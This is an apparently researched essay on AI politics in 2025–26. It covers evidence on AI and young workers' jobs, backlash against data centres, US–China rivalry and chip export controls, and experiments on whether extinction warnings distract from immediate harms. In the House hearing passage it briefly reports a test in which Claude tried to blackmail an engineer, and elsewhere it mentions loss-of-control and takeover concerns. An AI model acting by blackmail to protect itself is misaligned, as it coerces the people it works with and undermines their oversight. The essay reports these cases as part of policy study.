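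The bigger problem is that employers choose what reason to give for layoffs. As Brookings points out, a chief executive can more proudly blame AI for a layoff than admit to hiring too many people after the pandemic. Some companies also seem to cut staff to free money for investment in AI, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). In those cases, AI led to the layoffs without doing the workers' jobs.

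### What happened to young workers

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a Stanford team that studies the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The team's paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), cites Amodei's prediction as an example of the concern that led to the research. The team first published results in August 2025, three months after his interview.

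A year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

The 19 percent figure is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. If each group had started with 100 young workers, there would now be 89 in the first and 110 in the second, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Part of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The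 decline in the most exposed ones came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals.

In the same study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no general displacement of workers by AI, and other evidence supports this. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, according to SIEPR. Only 5 percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. These findings are consistent with the 19 percent gap, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so a shortage of vacancies for them may barely show in the national figures.

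It is less certain whether AI caused the gap. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. SIEPR cites two papers which found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT's release. Remote work is another possible cause, since it makes inexperienced staff harder to train.

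Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and control for remote work. But they concede that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and that it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. When they added controls for other causes, the decline became notable only in 2024. That timing weakens the claim that ChatGPT immediately put graduates out of work, but it makes a later effect more believable, because AI models were much more capable by then. AI probably explains some of the gap since 2024, though nobody has established how much.

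### Predictions, data and personal experience

Predictions came before most of the evidence. Amodei gave his interview before the Stanford team had published anything, and Sanders's staff asked a chatbot although the first payroll results had been out for over a month. Attention also did not follow layoffs closely. AI-related job cuts were low between July and October 2026, while candidates were campaigning on AI and Americans were more likely than the previous winter to call it a priority.

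But the predictions had some basis. The unemployment rate among recent graduates rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early 2026. In April 2025, a month before Amodei's interview, *The Atlantic* had already published "Something Alarming is Happening to the Job Market", one of several articles SIEPR lists as gloomy forecasts for white-collar work.

Few American workers say they have lost a job because of AI. In the summer of 2026, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,250 of them for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, and about 3 percent said this had happened to them since 2023, according to *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Three times as many said they had won a promotion or other advancement related to AI. Dixon's study has not been peer reviewed, and 3 percent of his sample is only about 38 people.

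Even 3 percent may be too high. Among roughly 160 million employed Americans, it would mean almost 5 million lost jobs, over 20 times the 214,218 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Challenger's count misses small firms, freelancers and companies that give another reason, but some survey respondents must also have guessed why they lost their jobs. But because the survey measured job losses, it could not count people who were never hired, the group that suffered most in the Stanford data.

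A graduate who sends out 80 applications and hears nothing knows that work is hard to find, but she can't tell whether employers are using AI, saving money because interest rates are high, or hiring someone older. Amodei's prediction gives her an explanation, which she may repeat to her parents and friends. Attention to job loss probably grew this way, as many people experienced or heard about a weak job market and then heard predictions that attributed it to AI. If so, the news influences attention to this danger more than McCombs and Shaw's argument about first-hand experience would suggest, because people who experience unemployment directly still have to learn about its cause from others.

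### From the electricity bill to the Senate

Voters can act against a data centre more easily than against a weak job market. A data centre usually needs a permit, and residents can ask officials at a council meeting to refuse it. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved pauses or bans on data centres before the midterms, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

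Electricity prices made data centres an issue beyond the towns where companies wanted to build them. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to northern Illinois, pays power plants to guarantee that they will be available in a future year, at a price set by auction. When PJM expects data centres to use more electricity, it needs more plants, and the price it pays every plant goes up. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers, so a family's bill can rise because of data centres in another state, including some that haven't been built yet.

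*'People really effing hate data centers'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. The grid's independent market monitor attributed 63 percent of the increase in the 2025–26 auction, or $9.3 billion, to data centres. Capacity payments are only one part of household bills, so bills rose proportionally less. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group, estimated the effect on an average home's bill at about $16 a month in Ohio and $18 in western Maryland. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association has rejected the connection to data centres.

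Candidates soon campaigned on electricity bills and data centres. Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity. In 2026 Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, held a rally in front of a site where OpenAI and Oracle were building. In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown called Republican Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and Husted's own party's Senate campaign committee warned that the issue was an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*.

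El-Sayed and Brown both won, but Democrats did well generally that year, so their victories are weak evidence that data centres influenced voters. In Ohio's race for governor, both candidates had proposed pausing construction, so voters could not choose between them on that issue. Republican Mike Rogers lost in Michigan after supporting a one-year pause, and Republican Byron Donalds won in Florida after proposing restrictions.

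A Republican primary in Utah is more informative because a swing towards Democrats can't explain the result. Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of the state's Senate, had championed Stratos, a proposed AI campus near the Great Salt Lake that could draw up to nine gigawatts of power. He also chaired a state body that approved early plans for it and could override county zoning. Residents feared for their water and the electricity grid. In June, Adams lost to Stephanie Hollist by 43 percent to 34, and two county commissioners who had backed the project also lost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026).

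Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025 but said in 2026 that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and defeated him. Abbott's reversal is better evidence than his defeat that the issue mattered politically, because he could have lost for many reasons but is unlikely to have given up such a prominent policy unless he expected voters to care.

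### Fear of AI or objection to a large building

Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fear "about being replaced by AI". Alex Roark, who heads the American Innovation Policy Forum, says people are objecting to the concentration of power in a few hands. He notes that many projects arrived under non-disclosure agreements, with no chance for residents to comment. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither man offers evidence of what most opponents think.

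In the August survey reported by Talking Points Memo, few people gave distrust of AI as their reason for opposition, and even fewer mentioned utility costs. A Heatmap poll from the autumn found that rising electricity prices were the top reason. The results on bills may differ because the polls used different question formats, but AI was not the main complaint in either poll.

The rules that towns adopt also suggest that people object to data centres as they would to any large building. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, banned data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts, whether they run AI or store family photographs. But a poll in December 2025 found that Americans would rather live near a prison or a nuclear power plant than a data centre, according to Truthout. That result would be surprising if only size and noise mattered. People may think that a prison serves the public, or that a nuclear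 plant supplies electricity while a data centre uses it.

Pollsters could separate the two motives by telling some respondents that a building is an AI data centre and others that the same building is a data centre for hospital records. Until someone does this, the evidence best supports the view that fear of AI is a minor reason for most opponents, and that dislike of technology companies makes them less willing to tolerate an unwelcome building.

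### A familiar danger without an agreed remedy

Presenting AI danger as job loss has clear political advantages. Voters remember earlier arguments about automation, know people who are looking for work, and worry about jobs whichever party they support. Politicians can also discuss job loss without explaining what superintelligence is or persuading anyone that it is possible.

Politicians don't agree on a remedy for job loss from AI. Chueri and Törnberg studied 33 national parliaments and found that parties disagree about how far to restrain AI at work and hardly ever propose compensating workers. Voters may be less divided. Working Families Power, a progressive group, surveyed 2,511 working-class voters and found that at least 80 percent wanted government support for retraining, according to The New Republic. Large majorities also wanted companies to give notice before replacing workers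 with AI and to pay taxes towards retraining. However, the group campaigns for such policies, and few people oppose help for unemployed workers when a pollster doesn't mention the cost.

These measures also fit the evidence badly. Notice periods, retraining for laid-off staff and a tax on replacing employees all help people who already have jobs. The Stanford results suggest that the people most affected are those who were never hired, and notice periods don't apply when an employer leaves a vacancy unfilled.

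Opponents of data centres have a much simpler demand, which may be why their campaigns have taken up worries about jobs. A few months after his report on job losses, Sanders introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on new AI data centres. A national pause might slow the spread of AI at work, but a local refusal would do little to protect jobs, because employers in a town that turns a data centre away can still buy the same AI services from a company with computers in another state.

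## How competition with China shapes the debate about AI danger

Many American politicians see falling behind China as a danger in its own right. The usual reply to people who want to slow AI down to protect jobs or prevent a takeover is that Chinese companies will carry on if American companies stop.

### From AlphaGo to the Paris summit

The rivalry between the United States and China over AI became prominent after two Go matches. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the game, which originated in China. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. Two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee has called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet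 satellite that shocked Americans into the space race. But the Obama administration had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016, so Chinese planners also had American policy to respond to.

Talk of an "arms race" spread in Washington after the Chinese plan appeared. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the commission warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Imbrie and colleagues counted four frames in news from 2012 to 2020 and found that competition was the most common, though many of the competition stories were about rival companies.

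China's target date had given Americans cause for worry for years, but most of them had not heard of any Chinese AI product until January 2025, when the company DeepSeek released R1. The model came close to OpenAI's best on several tests, and anyone could download it for free. DeepSeek said that the final training run of the model underlying R1 had cost less than $6 million, a figure that excluded earlier research and the purchase of the chips. A week after the release, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call".

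Two weeks after Nvidia's fall, Vice President JD Vance played down job loss and loss of control in a speech at an international AI summit in Paris, but still treated China as a rival. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. He promised that AI would make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and he warned other governments against technology deals with authoritarian regimes.

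The first summit in the series, held in Britain in 2023, was officially about safety, and both the United States and China signed a declaration that mentioned "unintended issues of control" (Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). In Paris, China signed the closing declaration but the United States refused. The move away from safety predated Vance, since the French hosts had named their event the AI Action Summit well before he took office or DeepSeek released R1.

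### The case against slowing down alone

The argument that a slowdown would help China is most persuasive when it starts from the fear of AI takeover. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of Chinese ones and pause for a year. Chinese developers catch up after nine months and are three months ahead when the pause ends. The dangerous systems still get built, but by a company that American inspectors can't enter. If AI speeds up AI research, the three-month lead could grow much longer. The United States would have given up its advantage and would still face the danger the pause was meant to prevent.

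A similar argument applies to jobs. A tax on automation raises costs for American firms, and if foreign competitors use AI freely, they can undersell those firms and put the workers the tax was meant to protect out of work anyway. This version is weaker because it applies only to businesses with foreign competitors, and a hospital in Ohio, for example, doesn't compete for patients with hospitals in China.

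Dario Amodei of Anthropic accepts much of the argument even though he wants slower development. In his September 2026 essay, he called the prospect of China taking the lead a "grave danger" to America and other countries (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He therefore called for a slowdown but also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The proposals fit together because a country with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. In the example, a six-month pause would leave American companies three months ahead. The argument works only against a pause that lasts longer than the lead.

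Critics of racing reply that a race makes loss of control more likely, because a developer can save time by skipping tests, and that neither country gains from a system nobody controls. A simple game shows how far these arguments hold. Each country develops AI either carefully, which is safe, or fast, which ends in loss of control with probability *p*. A country scores 100 if it leads, 20 if its rival leads and 60 if both are careful and stay level. Both score 0 if either country loses control. If both go fast, each has an even chance of leading, so each country's expected score is 60 × (1 − *p*).

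| What the two countries do | Your expected score if *p* = 10% | Your expected score if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 60 | 60 |
| You fast, rival careful | 90 | 50 |
| You careful, rival fast | 18 | 10 |
| Both fast | 54 | 30 |

When the risk is 10 percent, going fast is better for you whatever your rival does, although both countries would be better off if both were careful. An agreement would need inspections, because each side would gain by cheating. With these scores, you no longer gain by cheating on a careful rival once the risk passes 40 percent. At 50 percent, you would still go fast if you expected your rival to, so each side would need to be confident that the other was holding back.

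The scores are invented, and a politician who thinks a Chinese lead would be nearly as bad as extinction would choose different ones. But in both columns, slowing down alone is a mistake and slowing down together is better than racing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the risk is and whether China would keep to an agreement.

### The House China committee in June 2025

In June 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Most of it was about beating China, but members of both parties also asked about superintelligence and loss of control, according to *Washington is waking up to AGI*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

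Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's top Democrat, said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe, and announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether China, Russia or the United States might lose control of its own systems. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him, but Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. Another Republican, Dusty Johnson, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues.

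One witness, Mark Beall, gave members a way to fit these questions into a hearing about China. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, he described two races: the United States is competing with China for economic and military advantage, and humanity is racing against time to keep control of superintelligence. Beall wanted to compete hard in general but also to talk to China about a few specific risks and ways to verify an agreement. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, suggested something like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

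Job loss also came up. Shontel Brown, a Democrat from Ohio, asked how to keep workers in her district from being left behind, and Beall warned near the end that people could become unemployable as well as unemployed. Clark did not mention the prediction his chief executive had made about white-collar jobs a month earlier.

Tokuda left no time for an answer to her question, and the discussion of remedies still centred on the rivalry with China. Asked what serious mistakes Congress could make, the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken named weak export controls and too much regulation. Clark told Johnson that safety and speed did not conflict, since airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. When another member asked whether independent safety testing should be compulsory, Clark said it was too early to decide because the tests did not yet exist.

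Both accounts probably overstate how much the hearing was concerned with AI takeover, because their writers take the risk seriously and were looking for such exchanges. Still, members did raise the subject despite the focus on China. That focus may even have helped them, because a Republican who asks what happens if Beijing loses control of its AI doesn't sound as if he wants to hold back American companies. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had asked about AI systems doing their own research, took the subject further in November 2026 by becoming a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

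### What Chinese and American officials say

Published statements from China contradict Mahnken, who told the committee that the country had no debate about safety comparable to the American one. Wasil and Durgin collected examples up to mid-2024, including a paper by Peking University scientists who expected an "intelligence explosion" to end in catastrophe by default. A Chinese national standards committee told AI providers to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In the same requirements, it told them to suspend users who make three requests in a row for "illegal, unhealthy" content, so the Chinese government's idea of AI safety includes censorship.

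These statements show that the concern exists in China but not how common it is. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and many of the starkest came from academics, not officials. Their American examples have the same limit.

Statements by the two presidents are more relevant to whether an agreement is possible. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). Xi's position sounds closer to that of people who fear a takeover, but calling for human control commits him to little, and his government has not offered to stop developing any kind of AI.

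Chinese officials also suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. When Amodei published his essay, a foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. According to the Los Angeles Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing's obvious question was what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that restricts its access to chips. Amodei's plan needs Chinese cooperation to slow development worldwide, but the chip controls that protect the American lead make that cooperation harder.

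The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. On 20 September, four days before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Chinese state news agency's report, reproduced in Zhang (2026), *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, was mainly about trade and had one sentence on AI. Bessent gave more detail, saying they had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to a report in Arabic on Arab48.

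At the summit, the leaders agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue's name is misleading. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Trump wants the government to call all AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Researchers who search official documents for "superintelligence" after September 2026 will therefore find many that have nothing to do with AI surpassing humans.

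In November Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, he said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

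These talks support the claim that both governments see uncontrolled AI as a shared problem, but they are much weaker evidence that the two could agree on a slowdown. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, and exchanging test methods could make careful development cheaper, but neither lets one country check whether the other is secretly racing. Trump also still describes AI as a contest, saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the game's terms, the two countries have begun to discuss the score of 0, but they haven't given each other a reason to be careful first.

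### Why the China frame leads to chip controls

Export controls on chips are the main policy to come from treating AI as a competition with China. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can design or manufacture, so a government that controls those companies' exports can slow a rival down. The Biden administration introduced broad restrictions in October 2022. The controls appeal to politicians because they don't limit what American companies build at home and mainly hurt chipmakers and Chinese customers.

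Politicians who agree that China is the danger still disagree about how to use chips against it. Supporters of tight controls want China to have as little computing power as possible. Supporters of exports argue that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will depend on them, while a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Both sides can cite DeepSeek's success. Its engineers made a strong model despite the controls, but they used Nvidia chips designed to comply with the first version of the rules, so tighter rules might have slowed them. According to Transformer, by June 2025 Chinese cloud companies expected a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips to slow the adoption of DeepSeek's next model, which suggests that chip supply was a real constraint.

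In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent, although none had been shipped by then. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China.

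These approvals are hard to reconcile with the argument that America must not slow down. If a lead over China is so valuable that the country must accept more risk at home to keep it, selling China hardware that would help it catch up needs a very good justification. Keeping China dependent on American chips might be one, but only if China would otherwise soon make comparable chips itself.

### The Nvidia affair and the defence bill

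Many members of Congress already wanted stricter controls before the Nvidia scandal. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, whose original version would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip export licences (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By July lawmakers were trying to add that bill and two others to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy, and Beijing had denounced the attempt (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

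Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, has faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

The administration tightened some rules in the same weeks. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. A week later it put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

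Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He conceded that people had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China but said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology. He said he had seen no proof that Megaspeed was responsible and did not believe that Alice Huang was a spy (The Korea Times (2026), *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). The Justice Department is still investigating. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, said the main questions were how Jensen Huang had put national security at risk for profit and why the government had let him (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

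Shortly before the hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed to go into the final defence package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 4 December none of the bills was law, and both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the package has a good chance of passing.

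| Bill | Main effect, as described in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Makes exporters of advanced chips use location tracking or inventory monitoring |
| Match Act | Further restricts chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands, after negotiations with allies |

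Reports differ on the length of the ban. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described a revised version that would make it permanent, while Eastland's later report gives a minimum of 18 months. The difference matters to Nvidia and China, since a temporary ban would give Nvidia's lobbyists a date to work towards.

The scandal probably made the bills more likely to pass. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the same annual package. A year later the chip bills survived the stage at which the administration usually asks for final changes. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window, because the drafts and much of the political support existed before the scandal. But Republicans had also just lost both chambers in the midterms, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman had released the records of the chip approvals.

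The hearing also made competition with China an argument against an American company. Politicians usually invoke China to protect AI companies from regulation, as Trump does, but the Republican John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said Nvidia's disregard for national security had "endangered America's lead in the AI race" (KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026)). Warren went further and argued that Huang's conduct showed why Congress should regulate AI companies in general, according to AP. The three chip bills would do much less, restricting what companies can sell to China but not what they can build in the United States.

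## Whether one danger crowds out another

Crowding out happens when attention to one danger makes people pay less attention to another or worry less about it. For example, a Senate committee that spends a morning on smuggled chips can't spend it on layoffs or on AI systems that escape from tests. Most of the debate is about warnings of extinction. The distraction argument is that these warnings take attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography.

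People who fear an AI takeover can likewise complain that other dangers draw attention away from theirs. A legislator who sees AI mainly as a threat to jobs may vote for retraining and consider the problem dealt with. One who thinks mainly about competition with China may oppose safety tests because they slow American companies.

### Theories of limited attention

Both complaints assume that attention is scarce. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk developed this idea in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). In their model, problems compete for attention in the news and other public arenas, each with a finite "carrying capacity". A problem that succeeds in one arena is more likely to succeed in others, but it must stay dramatic to hold attention, so its promoters keep redefining it.

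Hilgartner and Bosk also thought people attend first to problems that affect them personally and may have little "surplus compassion" left for other problems. Applied to AI, this supports the complaint about jobs better than the complaint about extinction. A woman who fears losing her job may worry little about an AI takeover unless she believes it could affect her too.

Zhu's *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992) turned the idea into a testable theory. Zhu called agenda setting a zero-sum process, in which one issue can gain only as much attention as others lose. An American network newscast had 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

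With one rival issue, his model for the share of people who consider an issue the country's most important problem is:

Δ*P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

Here Δ*P* is the change in that share, *P* is the share in the previous period and *M* is the amount of news about the issue. *Q* and *N* are the rival's share and amount of news, and *b* and *c* measure how strongly news affects people. The first term represents people who switch from the rival to the issue because of news about the issue, and the second represents people who switch to the rival because of news about the rival.

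Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991. News about the conflict drew the public's attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and deficit news drew it back around the government shutdown in October. But news about either issue increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about damage to the economy.

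Zhu concluded that issues usually compete for attention, since four of the six relationships he tested suggested competition. But two of those four were not statistically significant, and he had to estimate the values for most weeks because he had only 16 polls for 48 weeks. Later work supports him more firmly. According to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0*, a notice from the research centre that Zhu directs, a study of 60 years of American public opinion found that competition between issues was more common than cooperation or peaceful coexistence.

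The dangers of AI could easily follow the same pattern as the recession. A news story about a model that can do a programmer's work for a whole day gives readers a reason to worry about jobs and also makes it easier to imagine a system that acts against its developers.

Zhu's formula also implies that the AI dangers draw little public attention from one another. In October 2026 only 1 percent of Americans told Gallup that unemployment was the country's most important problem. If a burst of news about AI takeover drew people from every other issue at the same rate, about one in a hundred of them would come from unemployment, and most would come from prices, politics and immigration. People who already worry about AI and jobs are probably easier to interest in other AI news, but even if they were ten times as likely to switch, they would be a small minority of those who did.

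### The critics and their opponents

The distraction argument is older than ChatGPT. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in 2016 of a "blind spot" in AI research. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence might distract people from pressing issues. One said that vivid thought experiments made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this did not mean it was the greatest risk.

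The argument became prominent in 2023, after leading AI researchers signed the statement on extinction. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made it in *Scientific American*, and the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They also claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A committee of the UK House of Lords later said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. More recently, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues have argued that influential plans for governing AI obscure well-documented harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

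*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps in the claim that extinction warnings serve the industry. The first step is that talk of extinction causes hype and investment, and the second is that these stop people from dealing with present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and governments can act on biased software while companies receive a great deal of investment. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, but questions whether they owe their prominence to talk of extinction. These objections weaken the claim about the industry, but they do not answer the simpler complaint that front-page space is limited.

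In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since sensible regulation has to deal with both. He criticises the *Nature* editorial for overlooking a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone, and notes that many experts put the risk from AI far higher.

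Price admits that limited time and money force choices. His rule gives a reason for somebody to study extinction, but it doesn't determine how many of a committee's ten hearings a year should be about it. A critic could therefore accept the rule and still think extinction gets too much time. Price and the critics disagree partly about values, but experiments can help show whether one worry actually displaces another.

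### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants in each experiment into four groups. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

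In the first experiment, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed likelihood with impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment asked all three questions.

They had registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, some results will look meaningful by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines, and an effect counts as significant only if it passed this correction:

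| Participants' rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability of causing existential risks | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability of causing existential risks | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| Capability of causing immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability of causing immediate harms | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
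| Capability of causing immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact of immediate harms | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction, by about 6 or 7 percent of the five-point scale's length. Only one of the seven effects on ratings of immediate harms was significant. It came in the first experiment, where the headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas distraction would have lowered that rating. This result fits the title of a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which claims that one worry about AI tends to come with others.

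The only effect in the other direction is the fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. It was very close to statistical significance, and it is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, whose published figures imply that the true effect was probably between about −0.2 and +0.4. However, participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be too small to matter much even if it were real.

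Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Still, the article's title is slightly stronger than its evidence. Hoes was more cautious in a University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### What one set of headlines can't show

The experiments measured concern, while the theories of Zhu and of Hilgartner and Bosk are about salience. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could give both extinction and bias a nine. Rankings test the theories more closely, because participants can move one risk up only by moving another down. The first two experiments included rankings, but the article's analysis concentrates on the ratings.

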